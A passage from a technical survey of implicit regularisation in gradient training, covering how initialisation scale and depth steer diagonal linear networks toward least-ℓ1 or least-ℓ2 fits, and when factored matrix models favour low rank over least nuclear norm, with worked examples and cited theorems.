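Woodworth and colleagues also proved how large or small α must be to guarantee a solution close to either end. Let ε be the tolerated excess and d the number of coefficients. The squared ℓ2 norm of the solution is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum if

α ≥ √(2(1 + ε)(1 + 2/ε) ‖β_ℓ2‖),

where β_ℓ2 is the fit of least ℓ2 norm. For the ℓ1 norm, α must be below both exp(−d/(ε‖β_ℓ1‖_1)) and (2(1 + ε)‖β_ℓ1‖_1)^(−(2+ε)/(2ε)), where β_ℓ1 is the fit of least ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 threshold grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks, but the ℓ1 threshold shrinks exponentially in 1/ε and in d.

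For the two-coefficient example with a tolerance of 1%, the theorem requires α above 19 at the ℓ2 end, although 0.43 is enough. At the ℓ1 end it requires α below about 10^(−87), although 0.02 is enough.

Part of the gap comes from the proof, which compares Q_α with the ℓ1 norm for all vectors of a given size, including those that do not fit the data, but part of it is real. When α is small, a coefficient of size b adds about ln(b/α²) − 1 to Q_α per unit of its size, so a small coefficient adds less per unit than a large one. For example, a vector with a single entry of 1 has the same Euclidean length as a vector with 10,000 entries of 0.01. At α = 0.01, the ratio of Q_α to the ℓ1 norm is about 8.2 for the first vector and 3.6 for the second. The difference between these ratios does not depend on α once α is small, so it becomes negligible relative to them only when ln(1/α²) is much larger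 than ln d. Woodworth and colleagues prove that Q_α cannot match the ℓ1 norm to within a factor 1 + ε on all vectors unless α is below d^(−1/4 − 1/(8ε)). For 10,000 coefficients, that bound is 10^(−6) at a tolerance of 10% and about 10^(−51) at 1%.

Whether these penalties matter depends on the data. The table shows the original example and two variants. The first variant replaces the 2 with 1.1, so that (0, 1) and (1.1, 0) have almost the same ℓ1 norm. The second keeps the 2 but gives the model 10,000 copies of the first input, each with its own coefficient. In all three problems, the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm sets the last coefficient to 1 and all others to 0. The entries are the values that gradient flow gives the last coefficient.

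| Equation | α = 10^(−2) | α = 10^(−4) | α = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| β_1 + 1.1β_2 = 1.1 | 0.711 | 0.853 | 0.931 |
| β_1 + … + β_10,000 + 2β_10,001 = 2 | 0.0006 | 0.610 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 copies and α = 0.01, the solution is still close to the least-ℓ2 one. If we make both changes, α has to fall to about 10^(−22) before the last coefficient reaches one half.

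Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove matching upper and lower bounds showing that, for a fixed data set, the distance to the fit of least ℓ1 norm falls as α^(2−2ϱ). (They write α for the starting size of the product, so their exponent is 1 − ϱ.) Moving from that fit to another exact fit makes some zero coefficients grow and may shrink the non-zero ones, and ϱ is the largest possible net shrinkage per unit of growth. It is below 1 whenever the fit of least ℓ1 norm is unique, because otherwise some other exact fit would have an equal or smaller norm. In the original example ϱ is 1/2 and the error is proportional to α. With 1.1 in place of 2, ϱ is 0.91 and the error falls only as α^0.18, so bringing β_1 down to 0.01 takes an α of about 10^(−11). Their upper bound is also proportional to the number of coefficients that should be zero,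 which explains the third row of the table.

For any one data set, the error falls as a power of α, but the exponential threshold has to hold for every data set of a given size, including those with near-ties and many irrelevant inputs.

### What depth changes

Woodworth and colleagues extended the calculation to β_i = w_(+,i)^L − w_(−,i)^L, again with all weights starting at α. For L ≥ 3 the coefficients obey β_i = α^L h(z_i), where z = X^T ν as before, every z_i lies between −1 and 1, and

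h(z) = (1 − z)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + z)^(−L/(L−2)).

The two limiting norms are the same at every depth. This surprised Woodworth and colleagues, because penalising the squared weights of a depth-L network amounts to penalising Σ|β_i|^(2/L), which favours sparsity more strongly as L grows.

Depth changes how quickly the solution approaches the ℓ1 end as α shrinks. At depth three, h(z) is about (1 − z)^(−3) when z is near 1, so a coefficient reaches size 1 only when z_i is within about α of 1. Any coefficient whose z_i stays a fixed distance below 1 has size of order α³. In the example with 1.1 and α = 0.01, z_2 is 0.99 and z_1 is 0.9, so β_1 is about 0.01³/0.1³ = 0.001. The depth-two network leaves β_1 at 0.32 for the same α, and at 0.23 even if its product also starts at 10^(−6). Matt and Stöger prove that for L ≥ 3 the error is proportional to α^L, and ϱ affects only the constant in front.

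### Sparse regression

Woodworth and colleagues tested how α affects prediction by drawing inputs from a standard normal distribution and generating outputs from a true coefficient vector with r non-zero entries of 1/√r, plus noise of variance 0.01. Gradient flow fitted the training data perfectly at every α, but the error on new data depended strongly on α. With on the order of r log d examples, which is enough for the least-ℓ1 fit to predict well but far too few for the least-ℓ2 fit, a small α was necessary for low error, and the error generally fell as α decreased.

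They then looked for the largest α at each sample size that kept the population error below 0.025. Close to the smallest sample size at which even the least-ℓ1 fit succeeds, α had to be extremely small, but with only slightly more examples a much larger α was enough. When they repeated the experiment with deeper models, ordinary starting scales gave near-optimal results once L exceeded two.

Matt and Stöger ran a similar test with 300 coefficients, five of them non-zero, and 60 examples. They computed the end point of training directly from its minimisation property instead of training a network. Without noise, the depth-two error fell quickly as α shrank. With noise of 3%, 10% or 40% of the signal's length, it fell much more slowly. An exact fit to noisy outputs needs many more than five non-zero coefficients, which pushes ϱ close to 1.

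In the 3% case they also measured the distance to the true coefficients. Networks of depth three or more came as close as the least-ℓ1 fit, and did so from a larger initialisation. Depth two did worse even when the product started at 10^(−7) (weights of about 0.0003). This comparison is more relevant because real data are noisy, and it favours deeper networks, but it assumes that all weights start equal.

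### Coefficients switch on and off

The formula β_i = 2α² sinh(z_i) also describes the path of training. A coefficient stays tiny until |z_i| comes close to ln(1/α²). We therefore define the progress of coefficient i as p_i = z_i / ln(1/α²), which gives |β_i| ≈ α^(2(1−|p_i|)). When |p_i| is one half, the coefficient has only reached size α. In the limit as α goes to zero, a coefficient is exactly zero while its progress is strictly between −1 and 1, and it can be positive only at 1 and negative only at −1. If we measure time in units of ½ ln(1/α), the progress of each coefficient changes at rate −g_i.

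Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that these rules determine the whole path in the limit. The model stays at a saddle while the progress values move at constant speeds. When one of them reaches 1 or −1, the model jumps to the point with the lowest loss among those where coefficients with progress 1 are not negative, those with progress −1 are not positive, and all others are zero. The gradient there gives the new speeds, and the model stays at that point until the next jump. The loss falls at every jump, and when the data allow many exact fits, the last point is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

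A two-coefficient example from their paper shows that a coefficient can return to zero after becoming nonzero. The best fit is (−0.2, 2), and the loss is ½(e_1² + 0.4 e_1 e_2 + 0.1 e_2²), where e_1 and e_2 are the differences between the two coefficients and their best-fit values.

| Time | Coefficients | Progress at the end of the wait | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 0.14 |
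| 5 to 6.7 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | (−1, 1) | 0.012 |
| after 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

At the origin the speeds are 0.2 and 0.16, so β_1 becomes nonzero first. Its sign is positive because the two inputs are correlated and β_1 compensates for the missing β_2. Once β_2 can grow, the best value of β_1 is negative. But β_1 cannot become negative until its progress has moved continuously from 1 to −1, so it drops to zero and stays there in the meantime. That move takes longer than all the training before it.

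The example also shows that progress carries over from one saddle to the next. When β_1 switches on, β_2 is already 80% of the way to switching on. At a later saddle, a coefficient with a smaller gradient can therefore switch on before one with a larger gradient, if it arrives with more progress. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this contradicts the common belief that saddle-to-saddle training always leaves a saddle along the direction of most negative curvature. Following that direction every time would amount to the older method of orthogonal matching pursuit, which need not end at the fit of least ℓ1 norm. After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that researchers in compressed sensing had already published the same algorithm for a different purpose.

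If any small group of columns of X is nearly perpendicular, and the r non-zero true coefficients have clearly different sizes, the model makes exactly r jumps. It learns the coefficients from largest to smallest, each at a time of about 1/|β_i|, and none returns to zero afterwards.

*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) had earlier proved that coefficients switch on and never switch off when β_i is proportional to w_i², every input correlates positively with the output, and no two inputs correlate positively with each other. These conditions imply at least as many examples as coefficients, so the best fit is unique. Even under these conditions, coefficients need not switch on in order of their final size. In a simulation with four coefficients, the last to switch on was the second largest in the final solution and brought the largest drop in loss.

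Both results describe the limit as α goes to zero. Pesme and Flammarion give no rate of convergence to the limiting path, and in their experiments the match got worse after each saddle. Their result does show that the time to reach the least-ℓ1 fit grows as ln(1/α), so going from α = 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* finds that the final approach to the solution also becomes slower as α decreases. Because a small α slows training, Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still gives good predictions.

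### Stopping early

The lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, minimises the loss plus λ‖β‖_1, and a larger λ gives a sparser solution. Averaging a diagonal network's coefficients over the training run so far gives nearly the same solutions.

The progress p_i at time t is the integral of −g_i up to t. For squared error the gradient is linear in β, so −g_i at the time-averaged coefficients equals p_i/t. The lasso solution satisfies −g_i = λ for positive coefficients, −g_i = −λ for negative ones, and |g_i| ≤ λ for zeros. The average meets these conditions with λ = 1/t, provided every coefficient that has ever been positive still has progress 1 and every one that has ever been negative still has −1.

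This fails when a coefficient returns to zero, because its average stays positive while its progress falls below 1. In the two-coefficient example at t = 10, the averaged coefficients are (0.033, 0.533), but the lasso solution for λ = 0.1 is (0, 0.6).

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) proves that the average minimises the lasso objective in the limit of small initialisation if each lasso coefficient, divided by λ, changes in only one direction as λ decreases. When the data violate this condition, Berthier bounds the error in terms of the size of the violation. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples. In the problems he plotted, the average came within 4% of the lasso optimum even when the condition failed, and about ten times closer when it held.

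A single run from a small initialisation therefore passes through approximate lasso solutions for all penalties, from strong to weak. On noisy data, the final fit reproduces the noise. Stopping earlier, like using a positive lasso penalty λ, gives a sparser model that does not fit the training data exactly.

### Starting weights of different sizes

So far all weights started at the same size, but suppose the pair for coefficient i starts at α c_i, with c_i fixed as α changes. At depth two, Woodworth and colleagues found that the c_i affect the solution for large α but not in the limit of small α. For β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 with c = (2, 1), a large α leads to (1, 0.5) instead of the (0.4, 0.8) reached from equal starting sizes, because the ℓ2 norm now weights each squared coefficient by 1/c_i². At α = 0.01 the solution is (0.04, 0.98), and it still tends to (0, 1) as α goes to 0.

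The sizes do matter at depth two if they shrink at different speeds. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that if the weights for coefficient i start at α^(k_i), the solution in the limit α → 0 minimises the weighted norm Σ k_i |β_i|. In the example, if the weights for β_1 start at α and those for β_2 at α³, this norm is 3 for the fit (0, 1) and 2 for the fit (2, 0), so training ends at (2, 0).

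At depth three or more, fixed differences in size are enough to change the limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization*, prove that a network whose coefficients are products of L ≥ 3 separate weights converges, as the scale goes to zero, to the exact fit that minimises

Σ_i (t_i⁺ β_i⁺ + t_i⁻ β_i⁻).

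Here β_i⁺ and β_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of β_i, and the positive numbers t_i⁺ and t_i⁻ depend on the direction of the starting weights.

They explain the result by comparing distances and speeds. Take one coefficient β = abc, with weights that start at α times (a_0, b_0, c_0), where c_0 is positive and the smallest of the three. While all coefficients are tiny, the correlation v between the input and the remaining error is constant, and the weights obey

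da/dt = v bc, db/dt = v ac and dc/dt = v ab.

By the conservation law for neighbouring layers, a² − c² and b² − c² keep their starting values, which are α² μ_1² and α² μ_2². We can therefore write the equation for c without a and b. With x = c/α it becomes

dx/dt = α v √(x² + μ_1²) √(x² + μ_2²).

The coefficient becomes large when x goes from c_0 to infinity. For positive v, this takes a time of D/(αv), where

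D = ∫ dx / (√(x² + μ_1²) √(x² + μ_2²)), from c_0 to infinity.

Zhao and colleagues call D the distance and v the speed. The coefficient with the smallest ratio of distance to speed switches on first. The distance in the positive direction is t⁺. If v is negative, x travels to minus infinity instead, and the distance is t⁻.

Depth two is different because its integrand has only one square root in the denominator. The integrand therefore falls off as 1/x, and the integral grows without limit as α shrinks, as ln(1/α) plus a constant. The starting weights affect only the constant, which becomes negligible next to the logarithm. At depth three the integrand falls off as 1/x², so the integral is finite and most of it comes from the region near the start, where the starting weights matter.

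For example, suppose the weights for β_2 start at α times (1, 1, 0.1) and those for β_1 start at three times these values. The distances are then 1.48 for β_2 and 0.49 for β_1. The equation β_1 + 2β_2 = 2 makes β_2 move twice as fast, but β_1 has only a third of the distance to cover, so it switches on first. It then grows to 2, which fits the data. Training ends at (2, 0) however small α is, whereas at depth two the same threefold difference would still lead to (0, 1).

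The starting weights can also favour one sign. If the three weights start at α times (1, 1, 0.9), the distance to a large positive coefficient is 1.03. The distance to a large negative one is 6.2, because c has to pass through zero while the other two weights are also small. A large coefficient keeps its sign until its weights have shrunk back to their starting size, as in the depth-two example.

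Zhao and colleagues use two equations in four unknowns to show that weighting the ℓ1 norm can change which inputs a solution uses. Minimising the ordinary ℓ1 norm gives a solution in which only the third and fourth coefficients are nonzero, with values 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the weight on the first coefficient changes the nonzero coefficients to the first and fourth, with values 1.0 and −0.71. Both solutions are equally sparse.

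The earlier results for depth three or more, by Woodworth and colleagues and by Matt and Stöger, do not conflict with this one because they assume that all weights start equal, which makes every t_i the same. With random initial weights the t_i differ, so a deep diagonal network approaches a sparse fit quickly as α shrinks, but not necessarily the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers only gradient flow in the limit of vanishing α, and they tested it on a two-layer model that started at 10^(−60), so their results do not show how strongly the weighting affects the solution at the scales people use in practice.

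## Matrix factorisation: low nuclear norm or low rank

Training a product of full matrices from a vanishing start ends at the exact fit of least nuclear norm in some problems, but in others it ends at a much larger nuclear norm and a lower rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that it always ends at the least nuclear norm, and proved this for a special class of problems. Others later found the exceptions. The conjecture extends a result for diagonal networks, where training from a vanishing start ends at the exact fit of least ℓ1 norm, because the nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm of a matrix's singular values.

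### The 2017 conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues considered the model X = UU^T with a square U, so that X can have any rank. They ran gradient flow to convergence from a fixed full-rank starting matrix scaled by α, and asked what happens as α shrinks to zero. They conjectured that if the end points approach a limit that fits the data exactly, this limit has the minimum nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data exactly. The same would also follow for two separate factors, because any matrix can be the off-diagonal block of a larger symmetric one.

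One experiment used 300 random measurements of a 50×50 symmetric matrix of rank two. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so almost every matrix that fits the measurements exactly is wrong. Gradient descent on U, where X = UUᵀ, still came close to the true matrix when the initialisation and steps were small, while gradient descent on X itself did not. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, gradient descent on U still reached a solution with low nuclear norm.

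They also fitted about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users from the MovieLens dataset, holding back ten ratings per user as a test.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factored model ended 6% above the least nuclear norm and predicted the held-back ratings slightly better.

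Finally, Gunasekar and colleagues exhaustively searched small problems with 3×3 symmetric matrices and four known entries. They tried all 15 patterns of known entries and ten values for each entry, and dropped the problems that had no valid completion. When the starting U had norm 0.001 or less, most runs ended close to the least nuclear norm, and the largest deviations were small enough to be numerical error. In some larger problems, however, a visible gap remained even at a starting norm of 0.0001. They suggested that the start might still have been too large, the numerical approximation too coarse, or the conjecture too strong.

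### The proof for commuting measurements

Each measurement is b_i = ⟨B_i, X⟩, where B_i is a symmetric matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for the case where U starts at αI and the B_i commute, meaning B_i B_j = B_j B_i for every pair. Commuting symmetric matrices share eigenvectors, so gradient flow changes the eigenvalues of X but not its eigenvectors.

The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the B_i. Add up these weights over the whole run, with their signs reversed, and call the result S, which is again a weighted sum of the B_i. If μ_k is the k-th eigenvalue of S, the k-th eigenvalue of X is

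λ_k = α² e^(2μ_k).

For a small α, λ_k can end at a positive value only if μ_k is close to ln(1/α). Let N = S/ln(1/α). As α shrinks, the eigenvalues of N tend to 1 in every direction where X has a positive eigenvalue. No eigenvalue of N can stay above 1, because X would then grow without limit.

Let Z be any other exact fit without negative eigenvalues. N is a weighted sum of the B_i, and X and Z agree on every measurement, so ⟨N, X⟩ = ⟨N, Z⟩. In the limit, the left side equals the sum of the eigenvalues of X, which is its nuclear norm. The right side is at most the sum of the eigenvalues of Z, because no eigenvalue of N exceeds 1. The nuclear norm of X is therefore no larger than that of Z.

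This theorem usually doesn't apply to matrix completion, because the measurement matrices don't commute. For example, the matrix that measures entry (1,1) has a single 1 in that position, the matrix that measures entry (1,2) has 1s in positions (1,2) and (2,1), and these two don't commute. The order in which training corrects the errors then affects the result, so the totals in S no longer determine X. Gunasekar and colleagues expected this effect to vanish as α shrinks, and their simulations seemed to support this.

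Arora and colleagues extended the theorem to any depth in their 2019 paper on deep matrix factorisation. For commuting measurements, the limit is the same at every depth, as it is in diagonal networks with equal starting weights. Deeper products therefore do not in general minimise a sum of powers σ^p of the singular values with p below 1, which would favour low rank more strongly.

In their example, training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0, and no measurement involves the entries (1,2) and (2,1). Setting both of those entries to 0.5 keeps the fit exact and changes the non-zero singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. The nuclear norm is still 2, but the sum of the square roots of the singular values falls from 2 to 1.93. Setting both entries to 1 gives an exact fit of rank one. Training reaches neither of these matrices, so "least rank", like "least nuclear norm",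 is not an exact rule for factorised models.

### Fewer known entries and deeper products

Arora and colleagues noted that the two rules give the same answer when data are plentiful. With enough known entries of a low-rank matrix, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm is the true matrix, and any method that favours low rank finds it too. They therefore varied the number of known entries in random 100×100 matrices of rank five and rank ten, initialising all weights with a standard deviation of 0.001.

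With many known entries, products of two, three and four factors all converged to the least-nuclear-norm solution, which was the true matrix. With fewer known entries, the factored models found solutions that had a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the least-nuclear-norm fit and were closer to the true matrix. The effect was stronger with three factors than with two, and adding a fourth made no visible difference.

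Dividing the starting scale by two and then by four lowered the effective rank of two-factor models further but left three-factor models unchanged. This matches the singular-value equation, in which three factors separate the modes at a much larger α than two factors do. Arora and colleagues also pointed out that the gaps in the 2017 experiments appeared where measurements were scarce. They concluded that no single norm was likely to describe the bias, but their experiments alone couldn't rule out that an even smaller starting scale would close the gap for two factors.

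### One missing entry

Minimising rank and minimising nuclear norm can give different answers even for a 2×2 matrix with one missing entry. Let both off-diagonal entries be 1, one diagonal entry be a known number c between 0 and 1, and the other be the missing entry x. The determinant is cx − 1, so the matrix has rank one when x = 1/c. The square of the nuclear norm of a 2×2 matrix is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. For x up to 1/c, this equals (x − c)² + 4, which is smallest at x = c.

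| Known entry c | x for least nuclear norm | Nuclear norm | x for rank one | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 100.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | none | none |

The two rules agree when c ≥ 1, where both give x = 1/c, and differ when c < 1. Doubling every entry in the row for c = 0.5 gives the earlier example with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?). For the symmetric model UU^T, a missing entry of 4 was best under both rules. With two separate factors, which allow negative eigenvalues, a missing entry of 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm.

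Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture using the matrix from the row for c = 0.01, multiplied by 100, which has first row (1, 100) and second row (100, ?). They placed it in the off-diagonal block of a 4×4 symmetric matrix so that it fits the model UU^T. Among the exact 4×4 fits, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has 1 in the missing entry and a nuclear norm of 400. The rank-one fit has 10,000 there and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

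Gradient flow provably converges to the rank-one fit as the initialisation shrinks to zero. In this limit, training follows greedy low-rank learning and leaves the origin along a rank-one path. All entries of the product stay positive on this path, and a rank-one product with positive entries has zero gradient only if it fits the data exactly. The first round therefore fits the data, and a second direction never grows. The earlier exhaustive search could not have found this example because it covered only matrices smaller than 4×4, which cannot contain a 2×2 block off the diagonal.

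The proof concerns only the limit α → 0, and for these numbers α must be extremely small to come close to that limit. The known entries, with a zero in the missing place, have singular values of about 100.5 and 99.5, so the two modes grow at nearly the same rate. In a two-factor model, α would have to be about 10^(−100) for the weaker mode's weights to be a tenth of the stronger mode's at escape.

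At ordinary scales, starts of the same size can lead to low rank or to low nuclear norm, depending on their direction. When the 2×2 matrix is fitted with two balanced 2×2 factors, gradient flow preserves the sign of the product's determinant, which is also why half of all balanced starts cannot reach a fully observed target. At an exact fit the determinant is x − 10,000. If both factors start at α times the identity, the determinant starts positive, so x must end at 10,000 or more. If the product instead starts at α² times the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, the determinant starts negative. With α = 0.001, x then ends at about 6 and the nuclear norm at about 200.1, close to the minimum of 200.

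### Norms that grow without limit

The last row of the table, where c = 0, is the example from *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020). Every exact fit has determinant −1, so none has rank one. But as x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank one.

If the layers are balanced and the product starts with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive, so x times the current value of the known diagonal entry always exceeds the product of the two off-diagonal entries. As the fit improves, the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the known diagonal entry approaches 0, so x must grow to keep the determinant positive, and it must go to infinity for the loss to approach zero. If the loss, half the sum of squared errors, has fallen to 10^(−4), no entry is off by more than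 0.0141, and x must be at least 0.986²/0.0141, or about 69. At a loss of 10^(−6), x is at least about 700.

Any norm of a matrix is at least a positive constant times the absolute value of each entry, so every norm diverges along with x, while the effective rank falls towards 1. Razin and Cohen define effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum.

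| Missing entry x | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Razin and Cohen proved this for every depth of two or more. The proof doesn't require a small initialisation, but it does require gradient flow, balanced layers and a positive determinant, which half of all balanced random initialisations have. It also assumes that the loss falls to zero, which they proved for two factors initialised at a multiple of the identity and observed in experiments at other depths.

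Starts in the negative half can behave in the opposite way. For any α, if the product starts at α² times the matrix of the known entries, it stays a multiple of that matrix and ends at x = 0, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The example therefore proves that no norm can predict the outcome for all starts, but not that training always lowers the rank as far as possible.

If the known diagonal entry is a small c instead of 0, x stops at a finite value instead of diverging, but a start with a positive determinant still forces x to reach at least 1/c. Moving the missing entry to another position changes only which sign of the determinant leads to the large value.

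In experiments with finite steps, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, as the theorem predicts, but then departed from the predicted curve. Smaller initialisation, smaller steps, balanced layers and greater depth all delayed the departure, and the effect of depth was largest between two factors and three. Balance matters because independently drawn layers start unbalanced, and the determinant of their product can change sign while the weights are still tiny, just as the product of two unequal single weights can cross zero. A small initialisation therefore helps in practice, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

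| Result | Depth | What the start must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm, commuting measurements | Two or more | Multiple of the identity, α going to zero |
| Rank one despite a 50 times larger nuclear norm | Two | Some overlap with the strongest mode, α going to zero |
| All norms diverge | Two or more | Balanced layers and a positive determinant, any α |

### Which entries are known

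The pattern of known entries matters as well as their number. In a two-factor product, entry (i, j) is x_i · y_j, where x_i is a row of W_2 and y_j is a column of W_1. The known entries define a graph with a node for every row and every column of the matrix, and an edge between row i and column j whenever entry (i, j) is known. If the graph is disconnected, the loss is a sum of terms that share no weights. Gradient descent then trains each connected component separately, and the unknown entries that link two components depend on how their hidden directions were oriented relative to each other at initialisation.

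In the earlier example, where only the diagonal entries, 2 and 1, are observed, the drawing has two pieces. With two separate factors and a small random start, both off-diagonal entries end near √2 cos θ, much as they did with UU^T. Here θ is the angle between the hidden directions along which the two pieces grow. The nuclear norm is 3 for every θ, the smallest possible with this diagonal. The rank is two unless the directions coincide. In a wide network, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are close to zero and training reaches a rank-two fit of least nuclear norm, even though rank-one fits exist.

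Suppose the upper right entry is also known to be 1. The drawing is now connected, and the matrix has first row (2, 1) and second row (?, 1). The least nuclear norm is still 3, with a missing entry of 1. The only exact fit of rank one has a missing entry of 2 and a nuclear norm of 3.16. The rank-one path out of the origin again has only positive entries, so it can stop only at an exact fit. By the theorem of Li and colleagues, a vanishingly small initialisation now leads to the rank-one fit. This fit has the least rank but not the least nuclear norm, the reverse of the result without the extra entry.

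The measurements also commute for the diagonal pattern, but not once the additional entry is included. If the known entries are all non-zero and link all rows and columns without forming a loop, exactly one rank-one matrix fits them, because once one factor entry is set, each known entry determines another. If the pattern is disconnected, infinitely many rank-one matrices fit, and the data don't push training to align the disconnected parts.

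### Where both rules give the true matrix

Recovery proofs avoid these conflicts by assuming measurements that leave little ambiguity, usually ones with the restricted isometry property. Such measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For some δ below 1, the sum of the squared measurements of any low-rank W lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of its squared entries. Random Gaussian measurements have this property with high probability if there are enough of them.

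Suppose the restricted isometry property holds with constant δ for matrices up to rank 2r, and two matrices of rank r have the same measurements. Their difference has rank at most 2r and all its measurements are zero, so it must be zero. Therefore only one matrix of rank r fits the data. When δ is small enough, that matrix also has the least nuclear norm. Matrix completion, including the problem with one missing entry, does not have this property.

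Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang proved in 2018 that gradient descent from a small initialisation recovers the true matrix under this assumption. They note that their proof does not extend easily to other measurements. Arora and colleagues note that such a result does not show whether training favours low nuclear norm or low rank.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, restate a theorem by Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and co-authors for two separate factors of width k. The theorem assumes the restricted isometry property up to rank 2r + 1, a small enough step size, and Gaussian starting weights whose variance ν, before the usual division by the layer's input width, is below a constant times k^(−27/2). For k = 100 and a constant of one, the standard deviation must be below about 3 × 10^(−14). Gradient descent then reaches an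 average squared error on unseen measurements of order ν^(3/10) k^(−3/20), with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the width grows. Halving this error bound requires reducing ν about tenfold.

The condition is much stricter than experiments require. Arora and colleagues recovered 100×100 matrices from weights initialised with a standard deviation of 0.001, on completion problems that the theorem does not cover. The proof shows that a small enough initialisation works, but its exponents probably reflect the proof method more than the model's behaviour.

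### Fewer samples than the nuclear norm needs

Some problems are too hard for nuclear-norm minimisation, but low-rank methods can still recover the matrix. In *Bilinear Sequence Regression*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2024) measured where this happens for a simple model of learning from sequences. Each input is a table of L tokens with d random numbers each, and the output is the table's inner product with an unknown matrix of rank r. This is matrix sensing with Gaussian measurements.

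A d×L matrix of rank r has r(d + L − r) degrees of freedom. Erba and colleagues found, with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, that the best possible estimator recovers the matrix exactly once the number of samples exceeds this count. The least-nuclear-norm estimator needs more samples, three times as many for square matrices of very low rank.

A further experiment used gradient descent on two factors, with d = L = 50 and r = 10. Exact recovery is impossible in this setting with fewer than about 900 samples. At 1,125 samples, gradient descent recovered the matrix when the initial weights had a variance of 0.001 or 0.0001, while the least-nuclear-norm estimator did not. When gradient descent started from the least-nuclear-norm solution, truncated to its ten leading singular values, it moved away from that solution and ended with a smaller error. Below about 900 samples, the nuclear-norm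 estimator was slightly better.

The comparison doesn't isolate implicit bias, because the factors had width ten, the true rank, so the model could not represent higher-rank solutions whatever the training method. The effect of the starting scale is easier to isolate, since every run used the same architecture. On noiseless data, gradient descent from weights of variance one did about as well as an exact fit drawn at random from all those the model can represent, and gradient descent from small weights did better.

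### Noisy targets

Fitting the data exactly is less desirable when they contain noise. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, asked whether the low-rank phases of training still occur when the target is M + E, where M is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues and E is symmetric noise. They assumed that every entry of the noisy matrix is observed and that every factor starts at α times the identity, so each eigenvalue evolves separately.

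After gradient descent learns one mode and before it learns the next, the product is close to a low-rank matrix. Wang and Chou proved that the product's effective rank (here the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value) then stays close to that of the best rank-r approximation of the clean matrix. Noise adds at most 2r‖E‖/λ_1 to the difference, where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the noise and λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue of M. If M has leading eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and ‖E‖ is 0.1, then for r = 2 noise adds at most 0.04, and the best approximation has effective rank 1.5. They also bounded the distance between the learned and the true rank-r matrices. This second bound is weaker when eigenvalues are close together, because a little noise can then rotate the eigenvectors a lot.

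In their simulation with these eigenvalues, more noise made training leave the rank-two phase earlier. Their equations imply that each eigenvalue of the product tends to the corresponding eigenvalue of the noisy matrix, or to zero if that is negative. This contradicts one of their theorems, according to which training finally converges to the clean matrix. The protection against noise therefore lasts only as long as the low-rank phase, and training has to stop during that phase to benefit.

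### Random weights that happen to fit

The explanations above attribute the choice among exact fits to gradient descent. But the factored form itself might make good fits more common, so that almost any method would find one. Under the volume hypothesis, this is true of neural networks in general, because among the weights that fit the training data, those that also predict well take up far more volume than those that don't.

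Alexander and colleagues studied matrix sensing with a procedure called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution until the training loss falls below a threshold. The procedure does not use gradient descent, so any success must come from the model's form and the chosen distribution.

The procedure fails for wide models. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width k grows with the depth fixed, the solutions that pass the check predict no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. For Gaussian weights, requiring solutions to pass the check changes the probability of good prediction by only about 1/√k. This is because a product of wide random matrices behaves like a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, so its values on the training measurements carry no information about its values on measurements outside the training data.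 The theorem covers linear networks and activations that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh.

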